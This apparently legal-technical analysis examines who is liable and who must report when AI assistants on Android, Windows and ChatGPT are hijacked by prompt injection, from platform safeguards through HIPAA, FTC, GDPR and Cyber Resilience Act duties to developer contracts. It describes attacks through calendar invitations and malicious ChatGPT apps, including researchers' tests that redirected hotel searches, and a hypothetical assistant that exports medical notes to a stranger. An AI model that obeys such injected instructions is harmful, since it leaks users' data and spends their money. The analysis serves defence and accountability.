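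9to5Google found the matching setting in a test version of Android. Users can choose to let the Google app operate other apps always, never, or only after Android asks each time, which is the default. According to utzcoz, a session can't start while the phone is locked. The source code also has a strict mode in which the assistant can open only the apps named at the start of the session. If Google has turned that mode on, hidden text in a restaurant's menu couldn't make Gemini open the user's banking app. This is a good safeguard because ordinary code enforces it, regardless of what the model has read.

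McCullough says users can watch Gemini work through a "live view" of the automated app and take over at any point. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* adds that a notification the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. Google also promised a history of the last 24 hours of activity and a setting for turning on automation app by app.

The live view helps only if someone is watching, and people mostly delegate a task so that they can do something else. Google still tells users, in small print, to supervise closely. Android Authority found a blunter warning in the feature's code: "You’re responsible for what it does on your behalf". Whatever its legal effect, the warning doesn't make users more likely to notice a wrong tap on a screen they aren't watching.

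The purchase confirmation is more useful. Google says Gemini is "designed to" require confirmation before it buys anything. In one of Google's illustrations, Gemini has prepared a DoorDash order and asks the user to complete it in the DoorDash app. If the user always places the order personally, a hijacked assistant can fill the basket with the wrong items but can't spend the user's money.

It's less clear what makes Gemini stop. Google says in the developer guide that Gemini "can" hand over control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, but describes nothing in Android that forces it to. If Gemini has to recognise a checkout from a screenshot, it might miss an unusual one, such as a button that starts a paid subscription with one tap. Injected text might also cause it to misidentify the screen. An investigator should ask Google whether ordinary code or the model triggers the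 stop.

Google promises the confirmation for purchases and, in McCullough's words, other "sensitive tasks", but gives no other example. Deleting records and sending out private notes ought to count as sensitive. Google had also said it was building new safeguards into Android against prompt injection when Gemini acts on a user's behalf. That is sensible, but it also shows that Google knew of the danger and thought its existing protection needed more work.

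Google's guide doesn't describe a way for developers to opt out. According to the guide, developers needn't change anything, and an assistant may limit which apps it automates. Google limits Gemini to a list of supported apps, and Siddiqui found that a listed app must also carry the right signing certificate. In India, Gemini can operate the food delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy. To opt out, a developer would presumably have to ask Google to remove the app from the list.

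Developers can still make some steps hard for an assistant. A fitness app could require a fingerprint before it deletes or exports anything, and Gemini can't supply one. Most developers would add that check to guard against a stolen phone, and it would be harsh to call them careless for not anticipating a tap from Google's assistant.

Most of the usual case against a developer disappears when it never gave the assistant access to its app. The developer may not even know that its app is on the list. Google selected the app, supplied the model and designed the stop before checkout. A heading on Google's page about connecting apps describes the preinstalled assistant as "in control" on this route. That isn't an admission of liability, but Google would find it awkward to argue that the assistant wasn't in control.

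However, some of the companies on the list may have agreed to be included, since McCullough mentions that Google was working with a small set of developers. An investigator should ask for any such agreement. Other companies object to assistants in their services. Amazon, for example, sued Perplexity in a case discussed with the other United States claims.

### Windows

Microsoft began adding similar features to test versions of Windows 11 in late 2025. Apps can offer functions through "agent connectors", which use the same open protocol as ChatGPT's apps, and an agent can also work in a separate desktop session under its own account. The features are off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, and doing so enables them for everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft later required agents to ask before reading the user's main folders, such as Documents and Downloads. The user can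 allow this always, never, or case by case. The consent covers those folders together, so a user who wants help with one spreadsheet also exposes everything else in them. Microsoft warns of "cross-prompt injection", in which malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. That warning would make it hard for Microsoft to call such an attack unforeseeable, and it might also count against an administrator who turned the features on anyway.

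### One conversation for every app in ChatGPT

Phones normally keep each app's data separate, and the assistant carries information between apps. ChatGPT's connected apps share one conversation, so a user can ask one app for a flight and then say "add the departure to my calendar", and ChatGPT passes the details to a calendar app. This sharing also lets text from one app influence how ChatGPT uses another.

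Wang and colleagues found that 75 of the 888 apps in OpenAI's directory on 4 May 2026 used a standard feature that lets an app post a message into the conversation. OpenAI couldn't remove the feature without breaking apps that use it legitimately, such as a language-learning app that asks ChatGPT for a practice sentence after a quiz.

The researchers also found undocumented options in this feature. One gave an app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions, and another hid the message from the user. They found no outside developer using either option in the published apps whose code they could analyse. The options seem to exist for OpenAI's own apps.

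The researchers tested the danger by building two apps, a malicious guide to tourist attractions and an honest hotel-booking app, and connecting both to their own accounts. In the first test, the malicious app left an instruction in the conversation, and when the user later asked for hotels in Tokyo, ChatGPT searched for hotels in Osaka. In the second, ChatGPT called the hotel app although the user hadn't asked for a hotel. Both attacks worked on all six models tested, though one needed different wording. Neither attack required the undocumented options.

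This is good evidence that the weakness is in the platform rather than in one faulty model. It's weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers report only whether each attack worked on each model. Their hotel app could only search, so the tests don't show whether ChatGPT would have asked the user before making a payment or deleting something.

The attacker in the study also had an app that the user had chosen to connect, an advantage that the attacker in the example case lacks. In the example, a legitimate calendar app passes on a stranger's invitation. The study's closest test put instructions in the data that an app returned, and GPT 5.5 Thinking received them but did not follow them. The study therefore supports the example case less directly than its result of six out of six suggests. However, one kind of test on one model doesn't show that calendar entries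 are safe, and the earlier attacks on Gemini show that an attack through an invitation can work against a live assistant.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, but the undocumented options still worked when they wrote the paper. They say OpenAI chose to have apps share a conversation so that the apps could work together, and they note that Android and iOS separated apps from one another before admitting outside developers.

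One proposal is to give each app its own separate context, with a checkpoint for anything that returns to the main conversation. Its proponents concede that the checkpoint would have to understand ordinary language, so it would itself be a model that an attacker might fool. OpenAI can therefore fairly argue that nobody knows how to make a shared assistant completely safe, but that doesn't excuse leaving the undocumented options open to outside apps, because OpenAI could block those options with ordinary code.

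OpenAI reviews apps before it publishes them, but this can't catch everything, because an app can fetch its messages from the developer's server, and the developer can change them after the review. Developers of honest apps can do even less to prevent these attacks. The hotel app answered the search for Osaka correctly, yet a user who ended up with a room in the wrong city would probably blame the app. Security researchers call ChatGPT's model in these attacks a *confused deputy*, a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into using them.

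### The example case on Android and in ChatGPT

If the fitness app had connected to Gemini through AppFunctions and its developer had not declared support for user control, Gemini would have had access from the day each user installed the app. When the 1,200 users asked about their week, Android would have confirmed that Gemini was a permitted caller and run the export.

For Harm A on Android, Google is mainly responsible for the missing check. Android's own checks treat medical notes and step counts alike, so whether the user gets a confirmation prompt depends on Gemini. After the invitation attacks of 2025, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, and exporting medication notes to an unknown address should be one of those actions. The developer is also at fault, though less so, because its function accepted any address the model supplied.

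For Harm B, the blame is more evenly shared. Gemini should have asked for confirmation before deleting three years of records. But Google's security page had described a nearly identical attack, and the developer could have kept deleted records for a month or required the user to finish the deletion inside the app. In Harm C, the confirmation prompt did appear, so the dispute is about whether it made the purchase clear.

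Screen automation would change the result, because a session opened to read the calendar could reach the fitness app only if that app was also part of the session. On the default setting, the user would have had to agree to include it. If the user had agreed and Gemini then exported the notes, Google alone would be responsible for the missing check, unless the app also made it too easy for a person to export them.

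In ChatGPT, the users would already have connected both the calendar app and the fitness app. Once connected, an app is available in every conversation, and ChatGPT can call it without the user naming it. The first missing check is one that would stop the invitation from triggering the fitness app's functions. Only OpenAI could build that check, and it chose a design without it.

OpenAI advises developers to use its confirmation prompts for destructive actions. This advice clearly covers the delete function, so for Harm B the developer's check is missing too. It covers the export less clearly, because an export destroys nothing, and a developer who read the advice literally might not have added a prompt. But OpenAI also warns developers to expect injected instructions, and a developer who took that warning seriously would not have let the model choose where to send medical notes.

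The evidence is also easier to find in ChatGPT than on Android, because an app in ChatGPT runs on its developer's own server, where the developer can log which function ran and which address it received. But the developer would need the conversation to show that the address came from a stranger's invitation, and only OpenAI and the user have it.

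## Who must report leaked health data and who answers for it

Finding out whose check failed in the example case may take months, but the first legal deadline for reporting the leak can pass within a day. The clock generally starts when a company learns of the leak, even if it doesn't yet know who was at fault. Each company therefore has to work out which laws cover it early in the investigation.

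Most of these laws concern Harm A, the leaked heart-rate readings and medication notes. They differ greatly between the United States and Europe on who must report the leak and whether the 1,200 people get any money.

### Where HIPAA stops

In the United States, responsibility for leaked health data depends first on whom the app works for. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the clearing houses that process their bills. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A fitness app that someone chose from an app store is usually neither.

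HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance on health apps that a patient can tell a hospital to send their records to an app of their choice. The hospital must send them even if it distrusts the app, for example because the app doesn't encrypt the data it stores. Once the app has the records, HIPAA no longer protects them, and the hospital isn't liable if the app later suffers a breach.

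If the hospital supplied the app, or a developer runs it on the hospital's behalf, the developer is a business associate and the hospital may be liable for what the app discloses. Merely accepting the standard terms for connecting to a hospital's system doesn't make a developer a business associate. HIPAA can therefore protect a medication list in one app but not the same list in another, even if the two apps look identical to the patient. An investigator should first ask for the developer's contracts with hospitals and insurers.

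Part of HHS's guidance fits AI assistants fairly well, though HHS doesn't discuss them. Under that guidance, a company that builds record systems for hospitals and separately sells a consumer app is a business associate for the record systems but has no HIPAA liability for the app. By that reasoning, a platform vendor that stores hospital records in its cloud business would owe no HIPAA duties for its consumer assistant on a patient's phone.

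If the fitness app did work for a hospital, the developer would have to tell the hospital about Harm A. The hospital would have to tell the patients and, because 1,200 people were affected, HHS within 60 days of discovering the breach. The patients couldn't sue under HIPAA itself, because Congress left enforcement to HHS and the state attorneys general.

### The federal rule for consumer apps

The app in the example is an ordinary consumer app, so it falls instead under the *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC first issued the rule in 2009 and rewrote it in 2024 with health apps in mind. The rule covers a "vendor of personal health records", meaning a company that offers an electronic record of someone's health information. The record must be managed mainly for that person and be able to draw on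 more than one source.

The fitness app almost certainly qualifies. The amended rule counts services that track medications, vital signs or fitness as health care. The app needs only the technical capacity to draw on several sources, even if it never does so, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The FTC gives the example of a blood sugar app that qualifies because users type in their readings and it takes dates from the phone's calendar, even though the calendar contains no health information. The rule also applies to foreign companies that hold the data of US citizens or residents, so it can cover a European developer with American users.

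The 2024 amendments define a breach to include an unauthorised disclosure, so a developer can't argue that there was no breach just because nobody broke into anything. The FTC had taken that view since 2021, when it wrote that a breach is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior".

The developer's remaining argument, that users authorised the disclosure when they let the assistant into the app, is also weak. Under the FTC's commentary, a user authorises sharing only if it matches what the company disclosed and what the user would reasonably expect, and a clause buried in a long privacy policy doesn't count as a meaningful choice. People who let an assistant read their step counts don't expect it to send their medication notes to a stranger.

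Encryption on the developer's servers wouldn't help either. The rule exempts data that is unreadable to whoever obtains it, but the export function produced a file the stranger could read.

The developer must notify the affected users without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. Since the breach affects at least 500 people, the developer must notify the FTC at the same time. Before 2024, it would have had only ten business days to tell the FTC. If 500 or more of the affected users live in one state, the developer must also tell prominent news media there.

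The notice must describe what happened, which information leaked and, if the company knows, who obtained it. According to the law firm FKKS, a company can send the notice by email only if it also uses another channel, such as a text message or a message inside the app. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the company knew or reasonably should have known about it. A developer that keeps no logs of its export function therefore doesn't get more time to report if a competent company would have noticed 1,200 exports.

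Penalties for violating the rule have been modest so far. The FTC had brought two cases by the time of the 2024 amendments. GoodRx, which sells prescription discounts, paid $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of passing users' medications and conditions to companies such as Facebook and Google. The developer of Premom, an ovulation tracker, paid $100,000 over similar disclosures to Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer.

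In theory, the penalties could be far larger. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so if the FTC counted each user whom the developer failed to notify as a violation, the maximum for 1,200 users would be about $64 million. But GoodRx and Premom also differ from the example because both companies chose to share the data after promising not to. They were penalized for failing to notify, and a developer that promptly told its users after an attacker tricked it would have complied with the rule.

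### Whether the rule reaches the platform vendor

The rule also covers "PHR related entities", which include companies that access unsecured health information in a personal health record, according to Venable's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). A company does this when its assistant calls a fitness app and reads back heart rates. If data leaks through the related entity's own product, that entity has the same duty to notify users as the app's developer.

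The platform vendor would presumably answer that it is only a service provider, like a company that hosts the app's database. A service provider has a much lighter duty. It tells the app company about the leak, and the app company tells the users. According to FKKS, whether a company counts as a service provider depends partly on whether it handles the data for the app's benefit or its own. If the two purposes can't be distinguished, the FTC will treat the company as a service provider, because users may be confused by a notice from a company they have never dealt with and should hear from the app they know.

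That reasoning suits an analytics firm working behind the scenes, but it fits the maker of a phone's assistant poorly, because the users spoke to the assistant and some may have forgotten that they installed the fitness app. The platform vendor also runs the assistant for its own customers and would do so without this developer. The more natural reading is that the vendor is a related entity with its own duty to notify, although the FTC hasn't brought a case that tests this.

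If the vendor is right that it counts as a service provider, it could take up to 60 days to tell the developer about a leak, and the developer's own 60 days to notify users might start only then. Both must still act without unreasonable delay, but in a bad case users could wait nearly four months.

The reporting rules are less likely to cover a separate model supplier. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and users' notes pass through them, it is probably a service provider to the platform vendor and must report a breach to that vendor. If the vendor licenses the model and runs it itself, as Apple describes its arrangement with Google, the supplier never holds the notes and has nothing to report.

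### Washington State and its private claims

Users can't sue under the FTC's rule. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, gives them a way to sue. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects there. Its definition of health data includes medications and vital signs, so it covers both kinds of record in Harm A.

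The act requires a company to get consent before collecting health data that it doesn't need for the service the user asked for, and separate consent before sharing it. It also requires security that meets a reasonable standard of care for the industry. A claimant in the example case would rely mainly on the security duty, pointing to an export function that accepted any address without requiring anyone's approval. OpenAI's and Google's published warnings to developers would help show what reasonable care looked like in 2026.

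Sharing health data with an assistant may be a problem under the act even without an attack. The act has an exception for disclosures to a company that the user already deals with directly, but that company must use the data only at the app developer's direction. A platform vendor decides what its assistant does with the data, so the exception may not apply. A cautious developer would therefore ask for the user's consent before an assistant reads any health data.

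The act applies to whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed, so claimants also have an argument against the platform vendor. *Maxwell v. Amazon*, an early private suit filed in February 2025, may help test how far that argument extends. The claimant accuses Amazon of collecting location data through software that other developers had built into their apps. This resembles the example of the assistant and the app, although Amazon allegedly wanted the data and the platform vendor in the example did not want the leak.

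Most of the 1,200 users would have trouble recovering damages. The act is enforced through Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which requires a claimant to show an injury to "business or property". Distress about a leaked medication list isn't such an injury. A user who paid for the app could argue that they paid for security they didn't get, and even a small loss is enough. A court can triple the actual damages, with the increased award capped at $25,000, and order the losing company to pay the claimant's legal fees. Someone who used a free app and lost no money would still have a weak claim.

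Washington also has a general data breach law with a shorter deadline than the FTC's. A company has 30 days from discovery to notify residents whose names leaked along with medical information, and must tell the state attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected. Other states have their own breach laws, so a developer with users across the country should plan around the shortest deadline that applies.

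### Who is the controller when an assistant calls an app

European law doesn't distinguish between hospital apps and consumer apps in this way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data is in a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. For a fitness app, the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent.

This is already a problem for Android's default of giving Gemini permanent access to an app's functions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, and a permission the user never saw is surely no better. A developer that relies only on the default may be breaking the law each time the assistant reads a heart rate, even before any attack.

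The regulation assigns duties by role. A *controller* decides why and how personal data is processed. Two companies that decide together are *joint controllers*. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. These roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, so a contract that calls the platform vendor a "processor" doesn't by itself make it one.

The roles are clearest when an app calls a cloud model from its own code. The developer chooses the data, the purpose and the model, so the developer is the controller and the company running the model is normally its processor. If that company also uses the data to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that training.

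When an assistant exports medication notes from an app, the export depends on decisions by both the developer and the vendor. The developer chose to store the notes and offer a function that exports them, and the vendor chose what the model reads and when it may call a function.

*Fashion ID*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2019, is the most useful precedent. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held that the shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, since the shop had made this possible and benefited from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

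By analogy, the developer and the vendor are joint controllers for the transfer when the app sends data at the assistant's request. The vendor is sole controller for what its assistant does next, and the developer remains sole controller of the records in its own storage. In Harm A, the app sent the notes out at the assistant's request, so both are responsible for the leak.

The vendor could reasonably reply that its assistant is like a web browser, whose maker isn't a controller of everything people do with it. The comparison is strongest if the model runs entirely on the phone and the vendor never receives the notes. But the Court of Justice has held that a joint controller needn't have access to the data, and the assistant, unlike a browser, can fetch someone's medical records without being told to. No European court appears to have ruled on an AI assistant yet, so a developer shouldn't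 assume that the vendor will accept the role.

Screen automation makes the vendor more likely to be responsible. When an assistant operates an app as a human user would, the app's developer hasn't offered the assistant anything, and so has hardly decided anything jointly with the vendor. The developer must still keep its own records secure, though. Users aren't controllers, because the regulation exempts people handling data for purely personal purposes.

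The separate model supplier again has the least to answer for. If it only licensed the model, it doesn't process personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply to it. If it hosts the model for the vendor, it is probably a processor with its own duty to keep the data secure.

### The 72-hour notice

A controller must tell its data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, on the news page of the security company Bright Defense, describes the current rule similarly. Medication notes in a stranger's hands clearly pose a risk, and probably a high one, in which case the controller must also tell the affected people without undue delay. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell its controller without undue delay.

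Europe's data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first, but it can't postpone awareness by leaving a complaint unread. It doesn't need every detail by the 72-hour deadline, since the regulation allows it to send details in stages.

Joint controllers should agree in advance who notifies. Without such an agreement, the safe course is for both to do so.

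The European Union may relax this deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Parliament's page on the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, reports that the Commission wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice only for higher-risk breaches. Harm A would still require notice, so the change would give the companies one more day.

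The proposal isn't law, so the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that they rejected the Commission's plan for a single European portal for incident reports and want one in each country instead. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), talks between the institutions can begin only after Parliament settles its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a December update from a Swedish business association, reported that Parliament had paused its work because of a split within its largest group.

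### What the 1,200 users can claim in Europe

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers financial or other damage from an infringement a right to compensation from the controller or processor. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

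A company tricked by an attacker will say that the attacker caused the damage. The court considered this argument in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people, one of whom sued because she feared that someone would misuse her data.

The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, so a national court has to look at the actual measures and risks. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the harm; it must show that it is in no way responsible for the event that led to the harm. The court also held that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage.

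The burden of proof matters a great deal here because the platform vendor holds the best evidence about the failed check. In a European claim, if the vendor is a controller, it has to produce that evidence to defend itself. It would have to justify rating an export of medical notes as low-risk and keeping that rating for five months after it received the report.

The developer has the same burden and a weak defence. It would have to explain why a function that handled medical notes accepted any address from the model without asking the user.

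Each controller responsible for the damage is liable to the user for all of it, so the user can claim the full amount from either the developer or the vendor. Whichever one pays can recover a share from the other. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty specific to processors or ignored the controller's instructions.

How much a user would get is less certain. The best-known figure comes from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled in November 2024 on a Facebook leak. Strangers had fed random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool, which matched them with profiles, and data on about 533 million users ended up online. As in the example, the strangers misused a function that worked as its developer built it.

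The German court held that losing control of personal data is damage in itself, even if nobody has misused the data and the claimant can't prove a specific fear. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate and sent the case back to a lower court. It also told that court to examine Facebook's default setting, which let anyone find a user by phone number, so a company with a permissive default for medical data could face similar scrutiny.

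At €100 each, the 1,200 users would receive €120,000. The sum could reasonably be higher, because the court listed the sensitivity of the data as a relevant factor, and medication notes are more sensitive than a name and a workplace. People also can't change the fact that they took an antidepressant, as they could change a phone number. But the notes went to one stranger, while the Facebook data was made public, which favours a lower award. The €100 was guidance in a German case and does not bind courts elsewhere in the Union. The Court of Justice has also insisted that awards must compensate, not punish.

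Few people would go to court for €100, but a consumer organisation could sue on behalf of many users at once under the EU's rules on representative actions. The companies should expect this claim to take that form.

The user in Harm B can also claim the €900 cost of restoring the records as financial damage under Article 82, because the destruction of data counts as a breach under the GDPR. This claim is separate from any claim under product liability law.

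Regulators can also fine the companies, but none of that money goes to the users. The maximum fine for poor security or failing to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double for unlawful processing of health data.

### Reporting the weakness as well as the leak

Since 11 September 2026, some companies have had to send a second report, to different authorities and on a shorter deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on hardware and software security, requires this report from manufacturers. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists two kinds of event they must report: vulnerabilities that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting, and incidents that severely affect a product's security.

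The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer files each report once, on the CRA's reporting platform. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by mid-September. The platform sends each report to ENISA and to the national computer security teams wherever the product is available, but not to the data protection authority, so the manufacturer's report doesn't replace the GDPR notice.

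A manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name. The act covers software as well as devices, and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists apps among its examples, so the platform vendor must report for its assistant and the developer for its app. The duty also covers products already on sale before September. On an Android phone, the company that sold the handset may be another manufacturer, and it must tell Google if it finds a flaw in Google's part.

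The model supplier has this duty only if it also markets the model as a separate product. A vendor that builds the model into its assistant reports on the whole assistant, including the model. The act covers products and the online processing they depend on, so it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, though it does cover the same company's phone app.

The act defines a "vulnerability" broadly, as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The example case meets that definition because the vendor's own ordinary code rated an export of medical notes as low-risk, and an attacker exploited that flaw 1,200 times. Whether an injected instruction exploits a vulnerability when there is no such flaw is open to argument, since a vendor could say that susceptibility to injection is a property of all language models. Even without a vulnerability, the leak would probably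 qualify as a severe incident, since it compromised the confidentiality of sensitive data.

Whether the developer must report is less clear, because an export function that sends medical notes to any address is arguably a weakness in the app too. A cautious developer would report it, especially since under the act, reporting doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. The act also exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later deadlines.

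The report the vendor received five months earlier didn't trigger any of this, because nothing in the example suggests that a criminal was already using the attack. The act's duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay applies only from December 2027. For now, the five months count against the vendor mainly under the GDPR, which requires it to prove that its security was appropriate.

### A timetable for Harm A

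Suppose the developer's staff confirm at 9:00 on a Monday that the app sent the notes to a stranger. The platform vendor first learns of this at noon, when the staff report it. The European rows apply to users in the EU, and the American rows apply to users in the United States, more than 500 of whom are in Washington State.

| When | Who reports | To whom | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Developer | Platform vendor | No fixed deadline, but only the vendor can stop the assistant's calls to every app |
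| Tuesday, 9:00 | Developer, if the export function counts as a weakness in the app | National security team and ENISA, through the platform | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning |
| Tuesday, noon | Platform vendor | The same | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Developer | Its data protection authority; also the platform if it sent an early warning | GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act, full notification |
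| Thursday, noon | Platform vendor | Its data protection authority, if it is a joint controller; also the platform | GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act, full notification |
| Without undue delay, so probably the same week | Developer and vendor, or one of them by agreement | Affected users in the EU | GDPR |
| Day 30 | Developer | Washington residents and the state attorney general | Washington's data breach law |
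| 14 days after a fix is available | Whoever reported a vulnerability | The platform | Cyber Resilience Act, final report |
| One month after the full notification | Whoever reported a severe incident | The platform | Cyber Resilience Act, final report |
| Day 60 | Developer, and the vendor if it is a related entity | Affected US users, the FTC, and news media in states with 500 or more of them | FTC rule |

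These deadlines are the latest the rules allow. A developer that notifies its European users in the first week and its American users two months later would struggle to explain the gap, and the FTC could well call that delay unreasonable. It makes more sense to notify everyone at the same time.

Before the developer sends anything, it should switch off the export function and copy its logs. If the assistant was Gemini on Android, the developer should also ask some of the affected users to save the phone's record of the calls, which utzcoz says disappears after seven days. It should also check its agreement with the platform, since Apple and others add their own contract terms on health data. Those terms can add to the developer's duties but can't excuse it from giving a notice the law requires.

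The timetable gets worse if the vendor finds out first. It might spot the attack while reviewing complaints about its assistant and decide it is neither a joint controller nor a related entity under the FTC's rule. In Europe it would still have to report the exploited weakness to the security authorities and tell affected users of its own product. In the United States it might not have to tell anyone, and the fitness app's developer could learn about the leak from the news.

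## Where developer contracts and app store rules place the risk

While the reporting deadlines run, the developer and the platform vendor will both ask who ultimately pays. The developer accepted a contract that addresses this when it joined the platform, probably by ticking a box, and it almost certainly promised to cover the vendor's losses. How far that promise protects the vendor depends on its wording and on what the law lets two companies agree between themselves.

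### What developers accept from Apple

Apple's Developer Program License Agreement makes developers "solely responsible" for losses and liabilities connected with Apple's software and their own apps. Apple published a revision on 8 June 2026, according to AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026), and the current text is dated 18 June.

On its most natural reading, the clause covers only losses that the developer and its staff incur and their own actions. A developer whose sales collapse after an attack can't recover the loss from Apple, but the clause doesn't clearly make the developer pay for harm to a user.

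Schedule 1, an attachment for free apps, goes further by making the developer solely responsible for all claims "arising from, or attributable to" the app or a user's use of it, including product liability claims. An app that charges users, as the fitness app does, also needs Schedule 2, so an investigator should read both.

Even under Schedule 1, the developer could dispute responsibility, because the schedule has no rule for a claim attributable to two products at once. In the example case, users were asking the assistant about their week, and some may not have opened the fitness app for days. The developer would say that the leak is attributable to the assistant, the vendor would reply that the app's own function sent the notes, and both would be right.

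Apple's AI terms don't fill that gap. A developer who uses the Foundation Models framework must follow Apple's acceptable-use rules and maintain "reasonable guardrails" to support them. That requirement is fair when developers call the model from their own code, since they choose what it reads and which tools it gets. It would be much less fair to use the requirement to blame a developer for the weakness that RSAC found in Apple's own filters.

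The App Intents terms mostly concern honesty and privacy. A developer may adopt a schema only if the app handles that kind of request. The developer must not give the system false or harmful information about what users do, and may use what it learns through App Intents only to serve users' requests or improve its responses. The terms include nothing about injected instructions, confirmations or risk ratings, or about who is responsible if Siri calls a function that the user never wanted.

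At least one company's lawyers have asked for more specific terms. A developer whose app submits time-off requests asked on Apple's developer forum whether Siri had its own terms, as Apple's maps do (*Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*). The developer had found only one section of the main agreement that mentioned Siri or App Intents. The June revision of that agreement still has no attachment for Siri, and Apple has not yet published terms for the custom actions it previewed in November.

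The health terms are stricter. Unless Apple permits it in writing, a developer may not use Apple's software or services to "create, receive, maintain or transmit" sensitive health information that identifies a person. Apple's definition of its software includes iOS, so a literal reading would all but bar an app from storing a medication note on an iPhone. Apple can't mean that, because it also sets conditions for apps that use HealthKit, its system for sharing health data between apps. The same clause forbids developers to make Apple a "business associate" under HIPAA, which suggests that Apple mainly wants to avoid taking on that law's duties itself.

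A developer who lets Siri read medication notes should still look for that written permission. If Apple treated this as a breach, the developer alone would have to make any reports required as a result.

Two other data rules matter more for Harm A. An app may pass HealthKit data to a third party only with the user's express consent, and only so that the third party can provide health or fitness services. The developer must also take "appropriate steps" to prevent unauthorised disclosure of any user data. An export function that sends medical notes to any address is hard to reconcile with that duty, and a vendor with Apple's terms would probably cite that duty first.

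### The indemnity and the $50 cap

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims. As far as the law permits, developers must cover Apple's losses, including lawyers' fees, from any breach of the agreement, their use of Apple's software and any claim about their apps. This explicitly includes claims about "social engineering, impersonation, financial scams, or any other fraud". A calendar invitation planted to manipulate an AI model is arguably a form of social engineering.

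The developer's promise to cover Apple's losses (the indemnity) has no upper limit and no exception for losses Apple helped to cause. TheNote's repost of Apple's announcement lists a clarification of the indemnity among the June changes. Apple may also require a developer to carry insurance that covers Apple.

In return, Apple supplies its software "as is" and doesn't promise that it will be secure or that Apple will correct defects. Apple limits its total liability to a developer to $50, about half of the usual $99 annual membership fee, except in some personal injury cases. It also says its software is unsuitable wherever errors could cause financial damage, yet its own security session features an assistant that orders tea, a task in which an error could cost the user money.

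Apple requires a developer's licence with its users to make the developer, not Apple, responsible for addressing claims about the app, including those under product liability and consumer protection law. Apple can enforce that licence against users, but they can't enforce Apple's agreement with the developer, because it isn't for the benefit of third parties. The 1,200 users therefore couldn't sue over the developer's promise to Apple to protect their data.

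### ChatGPT apps and Google Play

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) deal more directly with the requests ChatGPT sends to an app on the user's behalf. In them, OpenAI declares itself "not responsible for content or information from any App Requests". If injected text led ChatGPT to request an export to a stranger's address, that sentence would favour OpenAI in a dispute with the developer.

The rest of OpenAI's terms resemble Apple's agreement. The developer is solely responsible for its app and indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims relating to the app. OpenAI caps its own liability at $100. Most disputes go to individual arbitration unless the developer opts out within 30 days.

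OpenAI promises to maintain reasonable security for its services, a promise Apple avoids in its warranty disclaimer. A developer could argue that OpenAI broke this promise by leaving open the undocumented message options that Wang and colleagues reported, but would collect at most $100 if the argument succeeded. The developer's right to withdraw immediately if OpenAI's use of the app exposes anyone to harm is more useful.

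OpenAI bars apps from handling health information protected by HIPAA. The fitness app's notes fall outside HIPAA, so the app could handle them if users would reasonably expect it and had opted in where the law requires. The two companies agree that they are separate and independent controllers or processors, but a European court could still find that they jointly controlled the transfer.

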